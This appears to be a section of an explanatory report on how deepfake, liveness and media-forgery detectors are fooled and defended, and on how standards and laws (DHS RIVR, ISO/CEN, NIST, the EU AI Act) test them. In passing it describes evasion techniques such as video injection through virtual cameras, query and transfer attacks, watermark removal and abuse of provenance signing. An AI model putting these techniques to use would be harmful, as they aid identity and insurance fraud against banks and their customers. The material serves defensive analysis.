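Noise especially harms detectors that rely on faint traces. When Kayhan and Yan applied smoothing to speech detectors without any attack, AASIST's equal error rate rose from 1.2% to 14.4%, and Res-TSSDNet's from 2.2% to 21.6%. RawGAT-ST's rose only from 1.3% to 1.8%, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the detector. Under an adaptive attack, smoothing reduced AASIST's error rate from 64.2% to 32.5%, but several simple filters reduced it further.

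### A ceiling on every detector

Detectors also face a limit that no change to them can remove. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived it for machine-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but the mathematics applies equally to images and sound. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake material, which is the largest gap any single rule could achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of genuine items it flags. TV is 0 if the two kinds of material are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

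A detector at a fixed threshold is such a rule, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If f is the false-alarm rate, the catch rate is at most f + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under this highest possible curve is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
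| 0.2 | 68.0% | 21% |

At a distance of 0.5, the best possible AUC is still fairly high, but a detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate would miss about half the fakes.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to images in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. They found a trade-off between a detector's ability to separate real from fake and its resistance to perturbations. A robust detector has to give the same answer for an image and every image within a small distance of it. If many fakes have a plausible real photograph within that distance, the detector must either miss those fakes or flag the photographs. Diffusion purification, which Kayhan and Yan use to clean up recordings, can also help a forger, because Saberi and colleagues used it to remove faint watermarks from generated images.

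The main objection is that nobody knows how large the total variation distance (TV) is between real photographs and current fakes, or whether it will keep shrinking. The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's measured AUC. Yermakov and colleagues' AUC of 95.6% on fully synthesised faces implies a TV of at least 0.70 in that test. Even this minimum may make fakes seem easier to detect than they are, because the real and fake images in a test collection can also differ in source or compression.

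Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. A detector that sees several items from one source can combine the evidence. For n independent items, the distance is at least

1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

If the distance between the distributions of real and fake items is 0.2 for a single item, it is at least 0.87 for 100 independent items, which is enough in principle for a very good detector. An insurer could use this if one clinic sent it 100 fabricated scans. The frames of a single video help much less because they are far from independent.

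The ceiling also applies only to the evidence a detector receives. Extra evidence never reduces the distance and may greatly increase it. A generator could in theory match the statistics of real selfies perfectly, but a check like Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' could still reveal that the video did not come from a physical camera.

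## What protects a system whose detector can be fooled?

Operators can add controls that still work when the detector is wrong. Some make the detector harder to study or reach, and others rely on evidence that the fraudster did not supply.

### Limits on attempts and scores

An operator can limit what an attacker learns from a query attack by allowing only a few attempts and returning only "accepted" or "rejected", without a score. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends both measures. It also recommends restricting access to known partners, since an attacker could otherwise spread the queries over several accounts.

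An operator can also watch for the repeated queries an attacker makes while searching for an image that fools the detector. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of each user's queries. The system reduces each picture to a short list of features and compares that list with those stored from earlier queries. If a new picture is too similar to an old one, the system rejects it or bans the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such defence, Blacklight, cut the success of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. Some later attacks get past Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

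None of this stops a transfer attack, which needs no queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) treats transfer as a separate problem that needs its own defence.

These limits can also affect honest users, because a customer who retakes a blurred selfie sends a series of similar pictures, as an attacker might. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10% of honest attempts and locks the account after three failures. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of honest customers get locked out. If they have a lasting cause, such as a poor camera, the share could be as high as 10%.

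### Proof that the picture came from the camera

Trusted capture is a defence against injection. The bank's server sends the phone a random number, the bank's app takes the picture, and protected hardware in the phone signs the number, the picture and a report on the state of the software. The server checks the signature before it analyses the picture. The signed report on the phone's software is called an attestation.

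Young and colleagues consider this fairly manageable on current phones, which can report whether the expected app is running unmodified. It is much harder on a computer, where the owner can usually replace or alter any program. Signing also has to happen close enough to the camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that software that signs whatever pixels it receives will also sign an injected video.

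Fraudsters are then limited to presentation attacks, such as holding a mask or a screen up to a genuine camera, which liveness checks are better equipped to catch. But this defense can exclude customers who have an old or modified phone, or only a computer. If the bank lets them use an ordinary web page instead, fraudsters can use it too.

### Asking for something unpredictable

Tests like the prompts in an active liveness check are called challenge and response. Live face-swapping can copy the requested movement, but designers hope an awkward movement will damage the fake and make it easier to detect.

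*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people to perform random actions helps detect live face swaps. It used 108 live sessions with six people. In 72 of them, one of two public face-swapping tools changed the person's face and a virtual camera injected the altered video. In every session, the person sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering the mouth. A detector with no training on either tool had an AUC of 87.8% on the still segment and 98.8% when its scores were averaged over the actions.

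The actions may have helped less than these figures suggest. No single kind of action was clearly better than sitting still, and the AUCs ranged from 84.0% to 94.3%. Much of the improvement could come from averaging several segments instead of relying on one. Firc and colleagues did not test an equally long recording of people sitting still.

One challenge, covering part of the face, made detection worse against the tool FaceFusion, lowering the AUC from 91.0% to 84.0%. FaceFusion was running with a feature that keeps a hand in front of the swapped face, which may explain the fall. A hand also hides evidence from the detector, and *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) finds that every kind of face covering it tested reduced detection accuracy.

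The complete system accepted two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Rejecting one in nine honest customers is a high error rate. People who can't perform the actions would also need another way to identify themselves.

#### Challenges on voice calls

Challenges can also become obsolete quickly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes a system that gives a caller a vocal task and requires a response within about a second. The system also compares the voice before and during the task, in case the attacker briefly switches off the voice converter. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) found that a newer converter had made six of the system's nine challenges ineffective.

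Mittal and colleagues tried 20 challenges with 100 people and kept ten, including whispering and cupping a hand over the mouth. Automatic detection had an AUC of 88.7% with these challenges, compared with 56.0% on ordinary speech. These results are more than two years old, and voice converters may have improved since then.

#### Coded light

Some liveness checks flash colours on a phone's screen. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, proposed a similar check for video calls that uses the caller's computer display as the light source. Room lighting and makeup can interfere with this, so Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, displayed a shape on the screen and looked for its reflection in the caller's eyes. They calculated that the reflection would cover about 16 by 16 pixels at a distance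 of 30 centimetres. In recordings of two people, the shape was visible in real eyes, while the eyes produced by two live deepfake tools showed almost no correlation with it.

Newer face swaps may pass both tests. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, describe one that runs at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and aims to preserve the original video's lighting, pose and gaze. If coded light falls on the attacker's face, the swapped face may show it too. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and the swap might still lose a faint change or a tiny reflection.

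An operator who controls the room can do better by using the lamps described in *Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025), whose light carries a hidden code. The code marks any video filmed in the room, even on somebody else's camera, and makes later forgery harder, even for a forger who knows about it.

#### What happens as deepfakes get faster

A live fake takes time to compute, so a slow response is another warning sign. In Firc and colleagues' sessions, the median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds for genuine users, and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for fakes made with the two tools. Classifying sessions by response time alone gave an AUC of 73.2%.

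Kably (2026) simulated a much stricter timing test in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*. The user follows a dot that moves and changes brightness unpredictably. A real person's gaze follows the dot after about 150 milliseconds, and their pupils react to the brightness changes after about 290. A deepfake adds its own delay to both. The table shows the AUC for different delays and numbers of rounds.

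| Delay added by the deepfake | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 25 ms | 71.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| 10 ms | 54.1% | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| None | 50.2% | 50.1% | 49.2% |

Extra rounds don't help once the delay disappears. They also help less than the table suggests if an attacker's equipment is consistently fast, because Kably assumed that the delay varies independently from round to round. The simulation used no real eyes or deepfakes. An ordinary webcam would be poorly suited to such a test because it records only 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds.

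Current live fakes probably still have delays above 50 milliseconds, though a system can have a high frame rate and still have a long delay. *No Distillation Needed* (2026) describes a system for animating faces from speech that runs much faster than real time overall but takes 4.2 seconds to produce its first frame, compared with 83 milliseconds for the paper's own method. *Runway Characters* (2026) reports live conversation at 24 frames a second from a 57-billion-parameter model that produces four frames about every 161 milliseconds. Kably's test would easily detect delays of that length, but faster hardware and smaller models should shorten them.

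An attacker can also relay the dot to an accomplice and send back video of the accomplice's real eyes. Kably notes that timing cannot expose this and suggests checking throughout that the iris belongs to the right person.

### Signed records of where a file came from

A provenance record describes a file's origin and edits. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or program writes the record, links it to the file with a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) and signs it. A checking tool recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. Young and colleagues stress that a valid record does not prove the content is true. For example, a genuine camera can sign a photograph it takes of a fake shown on a screen.

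A missing provenance record is only weak evidence that a photograph is fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these records are optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Suppose 1% of claim photographs are fake, and valid records accompany 10% of the honest photographs and none of the fakes. A missing record then raises the probability of a fake only from 1% to 1.1%. An insurer that required a record would reject 90% of the honest photographs.

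Even the signed details can be wrong. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced a timestamp and changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and checking tools displayed the false details without a warning.

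An insurer may care more about when and where a photograph was taken than about whether its pixels were altered, since a genuine photograph of old damage can support a false claim. An honest claimant's photograph can also fail a check because its records have expired. One image passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

### Evidence from somewhere else

Some checks can work even when a fake fools the detector. A bank can call the customer on a number it already holds, and an insurer can ask a repair shop whether it worked on the car and what it charged. Debevoise also suggests asking for original documents by post, inspecting the damage over live video while an adjuster directs the camera, or visiting the site. Firc and colleagues mention a widely reported case in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of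 the company's chief financial officer. A call to the real executive's usual number could have exposed the fraud.

Calling a customer back requires a number that the bank has reason to trust, so it helps little when a fraudster opens a new account in a stranger's name. It also fails if the fraudster controls the customer's phone. Similarly, a dishonest repair shop can confirm a false insurance claim. Every call or visit takes staff time and delays honest customers, and Debevoise warns insurers against slowing or wrongly denying legitimate claims.

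How much a second check adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

Suppose a company's detector misses 10% of ordinary fakes and 80% of fakes optimised against it. The company can add a callback that misses 10% of frauds, whatever the picture looks like. Or it can add a second, similar detector. Of the fakes that got past the first detector, the second misses 60% of the ordinary ones and 80% of the optimised ones.

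| Frauds missed out of 1,000 | Detector alone | With a call back | With a similar detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fakes | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Optimised fakes | 800 | 80 | 640 |

The call back cuts losses by 90% in both cases because its failures are independent of the detector's. The similar detector helps least when the first detector has been fooled, which is when the company most needs a second check. Reading a cheque's amount in both figures and words has a similar weakness, since both readings come from one image that the attacker controls. Even a call back may not be fully independent, because someone who steals an unlocked phone may get both the customer's number and their photos.

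False alarms accumulate as well. If two independent checks each stop 2% of honest customers, together they stop almost 4%.

### What a human reviewer adds

People are usually poor at recognising good fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies that found an average accuracy of 55.5%. In the paper's own study, 1,768 volunteers judged recordings that included fakes from 138 speech generators. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as volunteers in 2021, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021. People seem to have become more suspicious of real voices. An automatic detector got 94.5% right, though some of the recordings may have resembled its training data.

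New fake videos are even harder for people to recognise. In *DF26* (2026), viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes in a new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two older ones. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), however, people had an average AUC of 93.1% on short videos and did better than automated detectors.

How well people recognise AI-generated still images depends heavily on which images they see. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Average accuracy on single images ranged from about 57% to 89%, and faces from the two newest generators were the easiest to recognise. But *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult, and accuracy was only 54%. That is probably closer to what a claims handler sees, because a fraudster can also choose the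 best of many attempts. Experience may not help much. Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that experienced professionals were only about 50% accurate on photographs of car damage that AI had altered.

Training reviewers works best when it covers the generator that made the picture, but a reviewer rarely knows which generator a fraudster used. In a study by Guo, Jia and colleagues, training on GPT-5's pictures raised accuracy on them from 82% to 94%. More general training barely changed accuracy on GPT-5's pictures and lowered it from 88% to 81% on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Accuracy had not fallen significantly five months later.

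Human reviewers can still notice things that a fooled detector misses, since an invisible perturbation doesn't change what they see. Seeing the detector's answer undermines this advantage. In Mittal and colleagues' tests on voice calls, accuracy was 72.6% for people alone, 79.4% for people who saw the machine's answer and 87.7% for the machine alone. When the machine was wrong, its answer misled people in 29.8% of cases. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgment before they see the detector's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

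Reviewers also need to check some accepted cases, because successful attacks end up among them. In the earlier example of a bank under attack, about 980,000 accepted checks included 800 frauds. A random 1% sample would contain about 9,800 cases, about eight of them fraudulent. Reviewers as accurate as the viewers in *DF26* would recognise about four of the frauds and wrongly flag about 2,350 honest customers. Calling the customers back, with a method that misses 10% of frauds, would find about seven of the eight if the bank already had a trusted phone number for each customer.

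## How is robustness tested, and what do standards and laws require?

A bank that buys a detector usually relies on tests that somebody else ran. In most of them, the testers run the detector on a fixed set of fakes and report the share it accepts, which measures the average case. In a worst-case test, an attacker studies the detector and searches for whatever gets past it. If m is again the margin between the score and the threshold, the two tests estimate

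average case: share of fakes x with m(x) < 0

worst case: share of fakes x for which some allowed δ gives m(x + δ) < 0

The worst-case share is always at least as high as the other, because the attacker can leave a fake unchanged. It may be far higher. In white-box tests, the AUC of every detector used to build RAID fell to 5% or less. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues draw a related distinction between robustness to ordinary shifts in the input (natural robustness) and robustness to deliberate ones (adversarial robustness).

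Fixed sets do let buyers compare products, though, because every product faces the same fakes, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The result of a worst-case test depends on the attacker's skill and patience. A failed search may only mean that the attacker was not good enough, and many defences that withstood their inventors' attacks were later broken. These differences are probably one reason why certificates and standards rely mostly on fixed sets.

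### What a clean run proves

A detector that stops every fake in a test may still have a noticeable error rate. If it accepts each fake with probability p, the chance that it stops all n fakes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

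p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 test attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At that rate, a bank facing 10,000 fakes of the same kind would expect about 100 to succeed.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier US government test in which four liveness systems stopped all of the more than 1,200 presentation attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the share that succeed would be 0.25%, but repeated attacks with the same object are rarely independent. If the testers had used 30 masks and photos 40 times each, and the result depended almost entirely on the object, the test would give little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

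The rule also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. A liveness check that rejects 300 printed photos could still accept every injected video.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally at a test centre in Maryland. It set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. The results came out in 2026 with vendors listed under aliases, although several have since revealed theirs. The table summarises the counts that Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported for each track.

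| What the systems did | Systems tested | Met every threshold | Met every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a selfie to an identity document | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Checked whether a document was genuine | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Checked liveness passively | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Checked liveness with user actions | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The selfie track had 1,632 volunteers and used three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* also reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high when the impostor was demographically similar to the customer. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate in that test. The higher rate better reflects the risk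 of fraud, because a fraudster with several stolen documents can choose one whose owner looks like them.

Document checks did much worse. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and a laboratory run by the department's investigators helped supply the forgeries. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the forgeries, so it was over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document. Biometric Update suggests that this system would at least block many fraud attempts.

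The liveness results varied just as widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these figures for three of the best systems:

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
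| An unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% | Not reported |

The unnamed system missed the 5% threshold for genuine users by about one percentage point but met every other goal.

Paravision (2026) argues that passive checks are no longer weaker than active ones. Its own product's results support this, but those of the other systems don't. Three of the six active systems met the threshold for stopping attacks, compared with one of the 12 passive systems. Paravision also compares its product with the only active system that met every threshold, but not with the one that stopped every attack.

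According to Incode, another vendor, the published attack error rate covers only the most successful type of attack, and is not an average across types. If a system stopped three types completely but accepted 13% of a fourth, the Rally would report 13%, whereas the average would be about 3%. This stricter measure is sensible because a fraudster can keep using whichever type works.

The Rally does not seem to have included optimised attacks. Paravision lists three classes of attack on the liveness checks: printouts and screen replays, masks and cut-out photos, and more expensive fakes that need specialised hardware. Neither Paravision nor Incode mentions injected video or a perturbation designed to fool a particular detector. The Rally is good evidence of how products handle the physical fakes that the testers chose, and most products fell short even against these. It did not test how the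 best products would cope with an attacker who adapts.

### Standards for presentation and injection attacks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main international standard for testing liveness checks. It defines how to measure errors and requires laboratories to report them separately for each kind of attack object, such as one type of mask. It doesn't set difficulty levels or a pass mark, as Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* points out, so testing laboratories such as iBeta choose their own. A claim that a product conforms to the standard therefore means little unless the buyer knows which attacks the laboratory tried and how many succeeded.

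Incode's results show how much the choice of test may matter. Its passive system came second among the Rally's 12 passive systems at stopping attacks. According to Paravision, the runner-up's error rate was eight times Paravision's own 1.7%, or roughly 14%. Within about three months, the laboratory iBeta certified Incode at its hardest level, with no attacks accepted and no genuine users rejected. Incode had improved its models in between, so the difference doesn't come from the tests alone. Incode doesn't give the number of trials behind the iBeta result, which a buyer would need to apply the 3/n rule.

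ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks on the sensor, so a product can pass without being tested against injected video. The European standards body CEN addressed this gap in November 2024 with CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Laboratories can use it to test defences against the injection method, such as a virtual camera, and separately against the injected material, such as a deepfake.

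The CEN specification excludes presentation attacks, attacks on other parts of the system, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that can sign a picture. A certificate would therefore not show whether trusted capture, potentially one of the strongest defences against injection, had been set up securely. The specification also excludes fakes that a system rejects for poor quality. This seems reasonable, since rejecting a blurred deepfake for failing a sharpness check does not test whether the system can recognise deepfakes.

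Laboratories have begun to offer tests of injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta tests products at up to three levels of difficulty.

An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft, although its comment period has closed (ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*). Experts in biometrics and information security are writing it together, and Biometric Update says publication is planned for 2027. The draft builds on the European specification and has almost the same exclusions. It will probably also score attacks by how hard they are to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. An injected deepfake with an optimised perturbation would fit the draft's scope, but ISO's summary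 does not mention optimising fakes against the product under test.

ISO has also registered a project, ISO/IEC 26655, on testing deepfake detectors in biometric systems. It aims to make results comparable and repeatable, and excludes any wider assessment of a system's security (ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*). That aim favours testing on fixed sets of fakes, as explained earlier.

### What US identity rules require

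The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further than the standards by setting pass marks. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) cover services that verify people's identity for federal agencies. The volume on identity proofing (2025) has a section on injection and forged media, which NIST lists as a change from the previous edition.

The guidelines separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The table gives the main ones for remote checks, from NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*.

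| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the picture | Controls that raise confidence in a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras | Authenticating the sensor or attesting the device |
| Forged media | Analysing every submitted file for signs of manipulation | Looking for traces of known AI generators, and adding human review |
| Documents | Capturing the document live, and comparing its printed data with any barcode or machine-readable zone | Independent tests of the document checker |
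| Live video interviews | Trained staff and random requests to the applicant | – |
| Testing | Periodic independent tests of face matching and attack detection | Independent tests of fraud controls, such as attacks by a hired team |

For the random requests, NIST suggests asking applicants to move an object between the camera and their face. This may not be the best choice, because in Firc and colleagues' tests, covering part of the face made one live face-swapping tool harder to detect.

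NIST requires liveness checks to keep the "impostor attack presentation accept rate" below 7%. This is the share of attacks that get through the whole system, including the face matcher. A liveness check that accepted 12% of masks could pass if the matcher rejected half of those. A laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate is below 7% if it tries 42 attacks and all of them fail, because a system with a 7% rate would block all 42 with a probability of 0.93⁴², which is just under 0.05.

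Document checks are allowed to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. At least two of the seven systems in the Rally would have failed to meet these generous limits. The limits reflect recommendations based on the department's earlier tests, according to Biometric Update.

NIST sets no limit on the share of forged media that a service may miss. The service has to test its analysis software on "available attack artifacts" and genuine files, record the share of fakes it misses, and give that figure to client agencies on request. It doesn't have to create new fakes aimed at its own detector, so the required test measures average performance rather than the worst case. A hired team of attackers could test the worst case, but NIST only recommends using one.

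NIST acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture cannot stop every injection attack. Its *Threats and Security Considerations* therefore recommends combining several defences against injected video, including passive and active liveness checks. The document doesn't treat AI as a separate threat, on the view that controls should address the attack, whatever tools the attacker used. That is reasonable for ordinary deepfakes, but it means the rules for forged media don't specifically cover adversarial examples.

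### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains.

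The EU AI Act doesn't specify how many attacks a system must withstand or how strong they should be. It leaves much of this to technical standards, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*). Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with the terms machine-learning researchers use.

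#### Lie detectors and fraud detectors

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists most of the uses that make a system high-risk. These include polygraphs and similar tools used by police, migration, asylum or border authorities, where other law permits them. A border system like iBorderCtrl would therefore be high-risk but not automatically banned.

The Act also generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and has banned it in workplaces and schools since February 2025 (European Commission's *AI Act*), except for medical and safety reasons. An employer who used a lie detector that inferred emotions from employees' faces would probably violate this ban.

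Most fraud detectors fall outside Annex III's list of high-risk systems. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It also exempts biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and the verification of travel documents at borders. Article 15 would therefore usually not apply to a bank's liveness check or voice countermeasure. The same is true of an insurer's detector of fake car damage, because the list doesn't mention claims for car damage. A deepfake detector could be high-risk if police used it to judge whether evidence was reliable.

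The list makes more sense as protection for people an AI system might harm than as protection against fraud. A false result from a police lie detector can threaten someone's freedom, whereas a bank that accepts a deepfake loses money, so it already has a reason to prevent this. But fraud detectors can also harm people by locking honest customers out of their accounts or letting criminals open accounts in other people's names. Because of the exemptions, the Act's rule on adversarial examples covers police lie detectors, which barely work, but not most of the detectors that fraudsters have a financial reason to attack.

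#### Dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

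A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2026, they published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development that month, so developers have no harmonised standard for showing that a system's resistance to adversarial examples is "appropriate".
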